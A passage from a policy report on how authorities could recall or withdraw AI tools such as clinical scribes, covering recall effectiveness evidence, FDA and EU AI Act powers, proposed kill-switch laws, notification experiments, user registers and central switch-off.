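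Much of the variation depends on whether the seller knows who has the product and whether the owner has a reason to act. Williams (2018), in *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report*, concludes that recalls with direct notice to buyers have been the most effective. The seller of a hosted AI scribe should be able to give such notice, because every user has an account and logs in regularly, much as the owner of a new car returns to the dealer. But doctors have less incentive to comply than car owners, who get a free repair. A doctor who obeys a withdrawal order may get nothing in place of a tool that saves time every day. Vehicle recall statistics may therefore be a poor guide to how many doctors would comply, even if all of them received the notice.

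### How the FDA checks recalls of medical devices

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, ranks recalls by how dangerous the product is to use. In a Class I recall, the most serious, there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm or death. In Class II, the product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or there is a remote chance of serious harm. In Class III, harm is unlikely. Devices themselves are classed in the opposite order, with Class I as the lowest risk.

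The company that carries out the recall also does the first round of checking. In an "effectiveness check", it asks recipients whether they received the notice and acted on it. FDA regulations describe five levels of check. The company contacts every recipient at level A, more than 10% but fewer than all at level B, 10% at level C, 2% at level D and none at level E. It proposes the level in its recall plan. The company should also send the FDA regular status reports that include the number of customers who responded and the quantity of product returned.

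For some recalls, the FDA or a contractor then runs its own "audit checks" by telephone, email or visit. If these show that a recall is failing, the FDA can send the company an "ineffective recall letter", warn the public itself or take legal action, according to GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025).

For the invented scribe, even a level D check, which would randomly sample 80 (2%) of the 4,000 listed organisations, would estimate the completion rate to within about ten percentage points. But the estimate would centre on 29.4% rather than the true 23.5%, because the 1,000 organisations missing from the list could not be sampled. A level A check would be more precise but would have the same bias.

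A sample can also be too small. Staff at the consumer product commission typically assign ten checks to a recall, and GAO found an average of 8.57. If staff chose ten places at random and all ten had complied, as many as 26% of all places could still be ignoring the recall (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The commission also did not reliably focus its checks on the worst hazards. It made 20 checks on a recall of fewer than 2,000 products with two reported injuries, but 15 on a higher-risk recall of more than 200,000 products with 115 injuries.

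The FDA's checks also fall short of the written procedure. GAO examined 3,934 device recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Manufacturers started all of them voluntarily, one at the FDA's request. FDA staff told GAO that they often did not read status reports or visit sites for audit checks, because they were short-staffed and gave priority to the most dangerous recalls and to the early stages of recalls. The FDA had begun hiring three more recall staff, but a federal hiring freeze in early 2025 stopped it from filling the posts.

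The FDA gave the lowest priority to ending recalls. A recall is "completed" when the manufacturer says it has recovered or corrected everything it reasonably could, and "terminated" when the FDA agrees. The FDA aims to terminate a recall within three months of completion, but 74% took longer. That percentage appears to refer to the 1,408 recalls the FDA had already terminated, since the others had no end date to measure. GAO counted three months as 90 business days, which is more than four calendar months, so its test was lenient. Class I recalls took an average of 263 business days, about a year, to go from completion to termination.

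At the time of the review, 62% of the 3,934 recalls were still open, although nearly two-thirds of the open ones dated from the previous two years. These figures do not show how many recalls dealt with every device, because the FDA terminates a recall when it judges that the company has made all reasonable efforts. A terminated recall may have left many devices in use, and an open one may have dealt with every device months ago. The GAO study measures the progress of recalls through the FDA and does not give the overall share of devices removed or repaired.

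People can keep using a recalled product long after the recall. Philips recalled breathing machines in 2021 because their foam could release toxic material. Some patients did not hear about the recall for months or years and kept using the machines, according to an investigation by ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette.

### What is known about recalled AI devices

Several research teams have used the FDA's public databases to study recalls of AI-enabled medical devices, most of which analyse medical images. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 devices to recall records in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events, partly because a single recall covering several devices counted as several events. Of the 182 events, 43.4% came within a year of the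 FDA clearing the device, about double the proportion for all devices cleared by the same route. The FDA had not closed 108 of the events (59.3%), including 20 that were more than three years old. The open share is close to GAO's 62% for devices of all kinds, so AI recalls do not seem to stay open unusually long, though the two samples cover different years.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices (4.8%), at a median of 458 days after authorisation. It takes the count from an earlier paper, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, so the two papers are not independent evidence for it. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. Lee and colleagues similarly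 found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices that lacked clinical validation.

Problems with how people used a device, as opposed to faults in its output, were also associated with recalls. Ren and colleagues estimate that reports of such problems roughly tripled the risk of a recall, but plausible values range from no effect to a tenfold increase.

AI scribes most closely resemble standalone software, which had a recall rate of 2.1%, compared with 12.1% for software combined with a physical device. Standalone software may be safer, or its makers may fix it without calling the fix a recall. Lee and colleagues note as a limitation that their count excludes software updates not labelled as recalls.

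Estimates of the share of recalls caused by software vary with the method. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, used the root causes in FDA records and attributed 46% of 162 recalls to software; another 23% were still under investigation. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* classified 113 recalls by the problem that occurred and attributed 75.2% to software.

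The studies by Lee, Ren and Chen cover how often, when and why recalls happen, but none gives the number of hospitals that installed the correction or stopped using the device. So even for regulated AI products, there is no completion rate to compare with the 65.8% for cars.

One difficulty is deciding what to count. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a paper about software that helps to detect prostate cancer, describes a safety notice for a fault that appears only with certain scanner settings. A hospital might have to disable one function for those settings and send the affected cases to a radiologist until the manufacturer supplies a fix. The number of installed copies would not change, even if the hospital did everything the notice required.

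### Measuring use of an AI tool after an order

For a hosted tool, the supplier's usage logs could provide much better evidence than returned letters. The logs record the account and time of each session, so the supplier can see which organisations were active before an order and which were still active afterwards. Account identifiers and dates would be enough to calculate the completion rate and the exposure day by day, without patients' data.

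The authority would have to ask for the baseline when it issues the order, or earlier, because vendors may delete old logs. The baseline should list every organisation that used the affected product in, say, the previous 30 days, including customers of resellers, and the model version if the order depends on the version. The authority also needs a rule for deciding when an organisation has stopped using the product, because a week without sessions may only mean that a school is on holiday.

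Some organisations would have stopped using the tool anyway. If 2% of users abandon a scribe in a normal month, about 100 of the 1,176 organisations in the example would have stopped without the order. Activity over the same weeks on a similar tool that the order does not cover would give an estimate of this rate.

Logs also have gaps, some of which would make a recall look more successful than it was. If a doctor switches from the banned scribe to a personal chatbot account, that looks like a success in the scribe vendor's log. Local copies may send the supplier no data. A developer can tell that a vendor is still calling its model, but usually not which clinics the calls are for. The supplier also has an interest in the result, the same weakness as in the car manufacturers' reports.

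A survey can reach some of the people missing from the logs, as the survey of GPs after the NHS letter did, but it depends on volunteers and their memories. A better complement would be to call or visit a small number of organisations chosen at random from an official register of all practices, care homes or schools, whether or not they are on the vendor's customer list. Inspectors could ask which tools staff use now, including on personal accounts. This takes more work than checking known customers, because if one practice in five used the scribe, an inspector would have to contact about five to find one user. But it could reach any of the 1,000 organisations missing from the list in the example.

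## Who can order a withdrawal, and from whom

NHS England addressed its 2025 letter about AI scribes to the organisations that used them, not to the suppliers. It funds general practice but does not regulate software companies. Other authorities can give orders to suppliers, users or both, depending on the law they act under. The EU's AI Act sets out these powers in unusual detail, although some do not apply yet.

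### Three powers in the EU AI Act

Article 20 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately, without waiting for an order, if the provider has "reason to consider" that the system breaches the Act (European Commission, *Article 20*). The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the cause and tell the authorities. The provider is the company that develops a system, or commissions one, and sells it under its own name. A reseller such as Accurx, which puts its name on Tandem's scribe, could therefore count as the provider.

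The legal category "high-risk" includes many systems that mark students' exams or screen job applicants, and AI in products that need an independent assessment under other EU laws, such as medical devices of Class IIa or above. A scribe that only drafts notes is probably not high-risk, so Article 20 would not oblige its provider to recall it, however bad the notes were.

The European Commission's *Article 79* page sets out the powers of each country's market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products on sale. If an authority has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk, it evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority must require the "relevant operator" to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less if the law for that type of product requires it. If the operator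 does not do enough in time, the authority restricts, withdraws or recalls the system in its own country and notifies the authorities elsewhere in the EU. If none of them objects within three months (30 days for a prohibited practice), the measure counts as justified, and they must take appropriate measures too.

The period of 15 working days, or three weeks, begins only after the authority has found a breach, and Article 79 sets no time limit for the evaluation before that. In the invented example of a scribe with 5,000 users, the scribe would stay in use for another 105,000 organisation-days if the supplier took the full three weeks. An authority that wanted a faster result would have to set a shorter deadline.

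The Act defines operators to include deployers as well as providers, importers and distributors. A national authority could therefore address an order to a clinic that had never dealt with the developer.

Article 93 concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page lets the Commission "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Another article lets the Commission fine a provider that ignores the request. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

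The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on recalls requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". The Act defines recall for AI systems but not for models. A developer that hosts its model could comply by shutting off access to it, but it is unclear what the Commission could expect of a developer whose model thousands of people have already downloaded.

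In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to give the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also makes the underlying model. ChatGPT is an example. National authorities remain responsible for a scribe that a vendor builds on another company's model. A national authority that suspects ChatGPT of breaking the rules has to ask the AI Office to act, and may wait up to four months to hear whether it will.

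### Which EU powers apply today

The Omnibus also postponed the rules on high-risk systems, because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing products were late.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Article 79, national procedure | 2 August 2026 |
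| Article 93, power over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 20, for listed uses such as education and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 20, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

An authority can order a recall under Article 79 only after finding a breach of the Act, and most of the requirements that a high-risk tool could breach do not apply until December 2027. According to a recital (an explanatory passage) in the Act, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, the procedure is meant for high-risk systems, prohibited systems and systems that break the transparency rules. For now, an authority could use it against a chatbot that does not disclose that it is an AI, but probably not against exam-marking software that gives the wrong grades.

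Tools already in use get a further exemption. The high-risk rules will cover a tool that was on the market before they took effect only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a charity could use an unchanged recruitment tool indefinitely without Article 20 applying to it. If the tool is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Omnibus does not specify whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change, which matters because vendors often replace models.

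### Device recalls, data protection and purchasing rules

American law gives the FDA a faster power over medical devices. If the agency finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, it must order the responsible company to stop distributing it immediately and to tell health professionals and facilities to stop using it. The company can ask for a hearing, which takes place within ten days of the order, and the FDA can then extend the order to a full recall. The FDA cannot require a recall from individual patients, or from hospitals if removing the device would be more dangerous than leaving it in use. The FDA rarely needs this power, since GAO found that manufacturers had voluntarily begun all the recalls it examined. They may do so partly because the FDA could otherwise issue an order.

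In the UK, the MHRA can serve notices under the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021 to suspend the supply of a device or restrict its availability on safety grounds. But neither the MHRA nor the FDA, its US counterpart, can use its device powers on a product that is not a device. Under the MHRA's 2026 guidance, many ordinary AI scribes are not devices, and US law excludes software for administrative support from its definition of a device.

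A data protection authority can stop a tool for reasons unrelated to the safety of its output. On 30 March 2023 Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training.

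The Italian order bound only OpenAI. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which also ran on an OpenAI model, stayed available in Italy. Clinics that enter patients' details into a chatbot are responsible for that data under the same EU law. The authority could therefore have ordered them to stop too, but only by addressing them separately. The power also depends on the company's cooperation. Before the authority issued a similar order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, the companies behind DeepSeek had told it that European law did not apply to them.

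Governments can also stop their own staff from using a tool. In February 2025, Australia told its federal departments and agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and devices. The US government banned Claude from federal agencies in 2026. Neither instruction bound private clinics or charities, although a government can extend a ban to them by writing it into contracts and grants.

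A funder or health service relies on the same kind of terms. NHS England's letter applied to practices whether or not they had a contract with the company that made the model. How far such an instruction is legally binding depends on what the practice agreed to when it accepted the funding. The funder can threaten to remove a vendor from its list of approved suppliers, but it cannot force the vendor to switch a tool off.

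| Route | Who receives the order | What it can require | Is a deployer with no contract with the developer bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20 | Nobody; the provider must act on its own | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall | No |
| AI Act, Article 79 | Any operator, including a deployer | Correct, withdraw or recall | Yes, if the order is addressed to it |
| AI Act, Article 93 | Provider of a general-purpose model | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | No, but it may lose access |
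| US device order | Manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer | Stop distribution, tell users to stop, then recall | Not directly; the company passes on the instruction |
| UK device notice | The person served | Suspend supply or restrict availability | Only if served |
| Data protection ban | Whoever is responsible for the data | Stop processing personal data | Yes, if the order is addressed to it |
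| Procurement ban | Public bodies | Stop buying or using | Only if it is a public body or its contract says so |
| Funder's instruction | Funded organisations | Stop using, as a condition of funding | Yes, as far as its funding terms allow |

### One supplier or thousands of users

If an authority orders the vendor of a hosted tool to disable it, every user loses access. A surgery could lose its AI scribe without receiving an order or opening official email. In the invented example, even an imperfect switch-off stopped about four times as many organisations from using the tool as notices did. If the authority instead ordered the deployers to stop, it would depend on 5,000 separate decisions to comply. To enforce the order, it might have to identify and investigate thousands of organisations, each with a right to reply.

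An order to the developer reaches further but is less precise. If the fault is in one vendor's instructions to the model, taking the model offline would also disable products that work properly. Even a limited order can cut off users it does not target. The US export control order of June 2026 barred only foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, but Anthropic shut out everyone because it could not check users' nationality.

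An order to the supplier does not reach local copies or personal chatbot accounts, and a supplier abroad may ignore it. An authority would therefore do best to order the supplier to disable the tool and, at the same time, order deployers to stop using any copies the supplier cannot reach. Article 79 of the EU AI Act seems to allow this, since "operator" covers both suppliers and deployers.

### Should there be a recall law for AI models?

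The United States has no federal law specifically for recalling AI models, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department relied on export controls. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* criticises the government for acting without a binding framework or a process that others could follow. It warns that allies may expect access to American models to depend on case-by-case decisions, and that people already suspect senior officials of choosing favourites for personal and political reasons. Anthropic argued that a narrow way around one model's safeguards did not justify recalling it, but no statute set out a test for when a recall is justified.

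A recall law could set a test for ordering a withdrawal, and existing laws show what it might contain. The FDA's threshold is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, which doesn't require certainty or a catastrophe. The EU's AI Office must send a company its preliminary findings, and explain the measures it is considering, before it formally decides that the company has broken the rules. It must then publish the decision with the company's name, which gives deployers a chance to learn of it. The company can challenge the decision at the EU's Court of Justice.

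American politicians have proposed several versions of this power, none of which is law. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The homeland security secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for a company that lacked a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for one that disobeyed an order. A federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

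Senate negotiators have drafted a separate bill that would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, including some of California's (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). California's current law on frontier models, SB 53, provides for incident reports, whistleblower protection and civil penalties (Governor of California, 2025), but it does not let the state order a shutdown. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required large developers to be able to shut their models down fully, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (TechRepublic, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*). In November 2026, Newsom's administration recommended that companies develop verified shutdown procedures and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading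 AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

A recall law can let an authority order a withdrawal before holding a hearing, as the FDA's does. This matters in an emergency, such as a model helping someone attack a power grid, when preliminary findings, negotiations and a 15-day deadline would take too long. EU product law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before a decision, but in urgent cases an authority can act first and hear the company afterwards. A recital that appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* extends these procedural rights to providers of general-purpose models. How fast an authority can act therefore depends mostly on how the law is written, though it will still need time to find out what has gone wrong.

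Misuse is harder to prevent. A government could use a recall power to punish a company it disliked, and a vague threshold would make this easier. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, objects that California's "emergency" and the "serious and immediate danger" in the SAFE AI Act, a House proposal, are both matters of judgement. A strict threshold, however, could prevent justified recalls. Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers a draft bill that would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), critics said this would let technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable. Still, the June order is a good reason to prefer a statute with an imperfect threshold to no statute, because the government took two models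 offline without a statute.

A recall law could duplicate product law for AI in cars and medical devices, and two regulators with different deadlines could give a manufacturer conflicting orders. Article 79 avoids part of this problem by adopting the deadline in the product's own law if it is shorter. The duplication would not arise for a scribe that is not a medical device. If it regularly left drug allergies out of patients' notes, the FDA and the MHRA could not use their device powers, and Article 20 would probably not apply. The American proposals would be unlikely to help either, because they mainly concern powerful models and catastrophic harm. A law meant for tools like this would need a threshold closer to the FDA's, and would have to let the authority give orders to the vendor as well as the developer.

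## Finding the users and getting them to act on a notice

An authority has to find deployers before it can order them to stop using a tool. Finding them requires traceability, the ability to establish who has a product after its sale. The recall experts Kantar interviewed for *Historical Product Recall Case Study Research* widely considered tracing the hardest stage of a recall.

### Why users of AI tools are hard to trace

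Suppliers and authorities mainly rely on five kinds of record, and each has gaps when the product is an AI tool.

| Record | What it normally provides | Where it fails for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Product registration | The owner's name and address | A doctor can sign up with a personal email address and name no employer |
| Sales records | The buyer | A free trial leaves no invoice, and a reseller may be the only company that knows the customer |
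| Device identifier (a code for the model or batch) | Which units are faulty | Software that is not a medical device may have no such code |
| Licence account | Who logs in, and when | A personal account does not show where its owner works |
| Alert system for clinics | A way to contact every clinic on an official list | The list does not show which clinics use the tool, and omits most charities and schools |

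Sometimes there was no purchase to record, because a supplier added an AI feature to software the organisation already had. The supplier can look up the account, but the organisation may not realise that a notice about the feature applies to it. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2020) found a similar problem among German website owners who had been notified of a faulty setting in Google Analytics, a tool that counts a site's visitors. In a survey afterwards, 19.5% of owners said they had not known their site used it.

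Records can also name the wrong person. When a manufacturer recalled 1,100 heavy trucks in 2017, the registered owners were often not the people operating them, so the manufacturer got the operators' phone numbers from their licences. Similarly, an AI scribe's account could be in the name of a practice manager who has left.

Even a good customer list may not show who has the faulty version. In the British case studies, the retailer that recalled a tumble dryer had contact details for nearly all of the roughly 250,000 buyers, but no serial numbers, so it had to contact all of them to find about 2,500 faulty machines. A reseller that does not know which model version each customer's scribe uses would also have to contact every customer.

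The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, told Kantar that suppliers can email customers who never agreed to receive messages, as long as the contact is necessary and proportionate and contains no marketing. Some suppliers worry that data protection law forbids such emails, but under this advice an AI vendor could send a safety notice to everyone who had signed up for a free trial.

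### Notices in British recalls

The small electrical item with the 95% return rate was a Christmas tree plug adaptor, which about 90,000 customers had bought. Loyalty cards identified the buyer in only 5–10% of sales, so the retailer put up notices in shops and advertised in newspapers, which it knew usually brought back about 10% of products. It then paid for social media advertisements that reached 20 to 30 million accounts, and the return rate rose to about 18%. Finally it emailed everyone in its customer database, and within nine days the rate was about 59%.

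The email probably prompted most of the response, but the retailer could not be certain because its measures overlapped. The timing was also lucky, since most of the adaptors were new and people were using them that month. The retailer advises keeping mass emails for life-threatening faults, since customers who receive too many stop opening them.

The truck manufacturer could better measure the effect of its notices. The usual letters got about 60% of the trucks repaired. It then sent postcards with a picture of the truck, the action required and a separate phone number, so that staff could count the calls from the postcards. The postcards, together with phone calls and texts, raised the repair rate to about 90%. Staff then pursued the remaining owners one by one until 1,097 of the 1,100 trucks had been repaired. An authority could easily compare two versions of a notice by giving each its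 own phone number.

Notifying a head office may not be enough to get its branches to act. In 2019 a food company with fewer than ten employees learned that a child with a milk allergy had reacted to one of its products, whose label did not list milk. The company confirmed the same morning that contamination was possible and told the supermarkets' head offices to stop selling the product. Some supermarkets blocked sales quickly, but others were slow or failed to clear their shelves, and the company sent its own drivers to check. Kantar's account of the case does not include the number of shops involved. Similarly, a chain of care homes or a group of schools could keep using a withdrawn AI tool if its head office did not pass on the notice.

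The company coped partly because it had rehearsed a recall. Most small firms are less prepared, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Efficacy of Withdrawals and Recalls*, which evaluated changes that British food regulators made to their recall system. The regulators had published guidance on recalls and a template for shop notices, but only 37% of small and very small food businesses knew about the guidance. Many learned of it only during their own recall. Those that used the template said it saved time and effort. Very small firms found a recall less daunting than they had expected because officials answered their questions quickly.

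The changes had little visible effect on public awareness. In 2021, 23% of consumers said they were aware of food alerts, compared with 21% in a different survey in 2018. Consumers told the evaluators that hearing about a recall depended on chance, such as noticing a poster in a shop. The evaluators did not try to measure whether the new system made recalls more effective, because they could not have separated its effect from other causes.

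### Experiments on owners of faulty computers

Computer security researchers have better evidence on what notices achieve. They can scan the internet for a fault, choose at random whom to warn, and scan again to see who fixed it, without relying on replies. Many of the people they contact run small websites and so resemble the managers who would receive a notice about an AI tool.

One of the first experiments to test whether emailed warnings get people to fix a flaw followed the discovery of Heartbleed, which let attackers read data from servers' memory. Three weeks after the flaw became public in April 2014, researchers traced more than 200,000 vulnerable machines to 4,648 contact addresses. They emailed a random half of the contacts on 28 April and the other half on 7 May. Eight days after the first emails, 39.5% of the first group had fixed at least one machine, compared with 26.8% of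 the second group, which had not yet been emailed. After both groups had received the email, the figure levelled off at around 57%.

More than 77% of the contacts never replied, but 59% of these had fixed at least one machine after three weeks, so the lack of a reply was a poor sign that a contact had not acted.

Several of the same researchers then tested different messages and delivery routes by warning thousands of network operators about three types of security problem (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, *You've Got Vulnerability*, 2016). Detailed emails sent directly to the operators worked best, but even these got no more than 18% of operators to fix anything within two weeks, and repeat emails did not help. For one fault, 9.8% of operators who received the detailed email had fixed something two days later. The figure was 3.1% when the researchers asked national computer emergency teams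 to pass on the warning, and 1.4% when they asked the American team to distribute it. One national team said it had received nothing from the American team.

Email often fails because nobody sees it. *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016) describes sending 35,832 reports about vulnerable websites, of which only 2,064 (5.8%) reached someone. When an owner did read a report, the chance of a repair was about 40%. Together, these rates suggest that only about 2% of the reports led to a repair. After a month, 74.5% of the sites were still vulnerable.

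Indirect warnings can work if they reach someone who can fix many cases at once. In *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024), an indirect approach led to repairs on 54% of faulty name servers, the computers that direct traffic to websites. Those repairs covered 98% of the affected domains, presumably because a few servers handled most of them. A reseller of an AI scribe may also be able to fix many cases at once, but a regional health body can usually only forward the message.

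Two German experiments had much better results, partly because researchers looked up each address by hand. In *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day*, Maass, Clement and Hollick (2021) contacted the operators of websites that were leaking information. Letters raised the repair rate by up to 25 percentage points more than emails did. Consumers in Kantar's online discussion group had called post slow and easy to miss, but this is weaker evidence because the group had only 24 people, who were predicting their own behaviour.

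The Google Analytics experiment was larger, with 4,594 owners. Maass, Stöver and colleagues varied the medium, the sender and the reason they gave owners for acting. The table shows the share of owners who had fixed the fault about a month later, before any reminder.

| Notice | Fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| Email | 33.7% |
| Letter | 44.4% |
| From a private citizen | 40.1% |
| From computer scientists | 38.6% |
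| From a university law group | 45.0% |
| Mentions visitors' privacy only | 30.4% |
| Mentions a breach of data protection law | 43.4% |
| Mentions the breach and possible fines | 49.9% |
| Least effective combination | 18.0% |
| Most effective combination | 60.6% |

A letter from the law group that mentioned fines worked best, and an email from computer scientists about privacy worked worst. After two months and a reminder, 56.6% of the notified owners had fixed the fault, and about 43% had not. Among owners who received no notice, 9.2% had fixed it.

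The reminder probably helped, contrary to what Li and colleagues found. Most of the early repairs came within seven to ten days of the first notice, so without a reminder few would have followed in the second month. But every owner who had not acted was due to receive a reminder, so there was no comparison group. Some recipients also began to recognise the senders and stopped reading their messages closely.

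These rates may be too optimistic for an AI recall, because changing one setting is much easier for a website owner than giving up a scribe is for a doctor. But a health service has more authority over a surgery than a university has over a stranger's website. Because notices had produced disappointing results, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) tested disconnecting faulty systems until their owners repaired them, in *Tell Me You Fixed It*.

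### What to put in a notice

A notice to a small organisation has to work for a reader who has a few minutes and no technical help. Here is an example for an invented scribe:

> **Stop using ClearNote 4 by 5 pm on Friday 12 March.** It can leave drug allergies out of patients' notes. It may appear in your software as "Consultation Assistant". To check, open Settings, then About, and look for "ClearNote 4". If you have it, switch it off for all staff under Settings, then Features. Reply by the same deadline with one letter: A if you had it and have stopped using it, B if you do not have it, or C if you need help. If you have questions, call Priya Shah on 01632 960147 between 8 am and 8 pm. This notice is also on the health service's website.

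The notice should give the product name that users see on the screen, including any name a reseller uses. Online marketplaces told Kantar that recall notices often lacked the detail they needed to identify a product. One marketplace removed unbranded teddy bears because they resembled the bear in a recall photograph. A vague notice about AI scribes could likewise lead surgeries to stop using safe products and miss dangerous ones.

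Recipients also want to check for themselves. Maass, Stöver and colleagues provided a web page that tested any site for the Google Analytics fault, and about 47% of the notified owners appear to have used it. A quarter of the sites that became compliant did so within 3.3 minutes of their first test. People also tested more than 12,000 websites that were not in the study. A similar page for AI tools, where a manager could type in a product name, might reach users the supplier had missed.

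In the notice, the authority should ask for one action that the recipient can take. The researchers had to exclude 22 websites because only the hosting company, WordPress.com, could change the setting. A surgery may also be unable to act if its software supplier controls the AI feature. Recipients may also do more than they were asked. Of the owners who fixed the fault, 36% removed Google Analytics completely, although changing the setting would have been enough. An authority that wants surgeries to turn off one function should say clearly that they can keep using the rest.

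A notice probably needs only one sentence about the danger. In the German experiment on leaking websites, describing possible attacks sometimes lowered the repair rate. Li and colleagues favoured detailed messages, but those details helped operators understand the fault. Putting the instructions in the notice is also safer than linking to them. Only about 17% of the people who received a link from Li and colleagues opened it, and at most 40% of those fixed the fault.

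There is less evidence that the deadline and the required reply work, because the notices about Google Analytics included neither. The reply is useful mainly for follow-up. The tumble dryer retailer recorded who had responded so that it could focus on the rest, and eventually its delivery drivers knocked on doors. Managers may reply "A" without checking, so the authority would still have to call a random sample.

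A named person with a phone number can reassure managers who suspect a scam and help those who are stuck. Of about 4,000 owners notified about Google Analytics, 764 contacted the researchers. Of those, 204 asked for help making or checking the repair, and 32 asked whether the message was genuine. Some offered the researchers their passwords. At the same rate, a notice to 5,000 organisations would prompt about 950 to get in touch, so the authority should have staff ready before sending it.

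In an urgent recall, an authority should contact users faster than the post allows. It could email everyone and send letters on the first day, then telephone those who have not replied by the deadline. The supplier of a hosted tool could also display the notice when users log in. A car manufacturer told Kantar that messages on a car's screen would be almost impossible to miss. They reach whoever is driving, even if the registered owner has moved house. Similarly, a message inside an AI scribe would reach the doctor without the practice manager having to pass it on.

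### Should there be a register of AI tools?

A register of deployed AI tools would record which organisations use which products, so an authority could immediately contact those using a recalled product. NHS England's scribe registry lists only suppliers. *Behind the Curtain* (2025) proposes a narrower database for website security, with shared contacts that researchers could use to warn site owners about faults.

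The benefit of a register depends on how many users are missing from existing lists. In the invented example of a scribe with 5,000 users, where suppliers' lists covered 80% of them, another 294 organisations would stop using the tool if the list were complete. If 30,000 clinics, care homes, schools and charities each spent two hours a year updating their entries, the total would be 60,000 hours, roughly the work of 35 full-time staff. With one recall a year, that is about 200 hours of paperwork for each additional organisation that stopped. The register would be more worthwhile if recalls were frequent, if the tools were very dangerous, or if the authority also used it for other purposes, such as measuring completion rates.

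Registers also go out of date. Domain names have one, WHOIS, which is supposed to show whom to contact about a website. In some notification experiments, more than half of the emails to WHOIS contacts and to standard addresses bounced. Privacy law has since made WHOIS addresses harder to obtain. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) still lists finding contacts and low delivery rates as the main problems with email. German law requires almost every website to publish its owner's current contact details on the site. When Maass, Stöver and colleagues used those details, only 3.5% of their emails bounced and 5.8% of their letters came back, although spam filters may have silently discarded more emails. Owners probably keep these details current because customers use them too.

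A less burdensome option is to require each vendor and reseller to keep an up-to-date list of its customers, including those on free trials, and to give it to the authority within a day of a withdrawal order. Vendors of hosted tools already have most of this information in their account records, and small organisations would have no extra forms to fill in. The list would not cover local copies that customers had downloaded without an account. For the most dangerous tools, it might be worth requiring deployers to register those copies.

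Neither kind of register would capture much unofficial use, because practices may not know about it and personal accounts may not include an employer's name. Compulsory registration could even increase unofficial use if staff hid tools they expected their managers to forbid. To reach these users, an authority would have to write to all doctors through their employers and professional bodies.

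## Switching a tool off centrally

In the Google Analytics experiment, about 40% of website owners still had the fault a month after being sent even the most effective notice. Switching a tool off centrally avoids much of this problem because users do not have to read or act on a notice. How the supplier can do this depends on where the software runs and which other companies' products it needs.

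### How a supplier stops a tool

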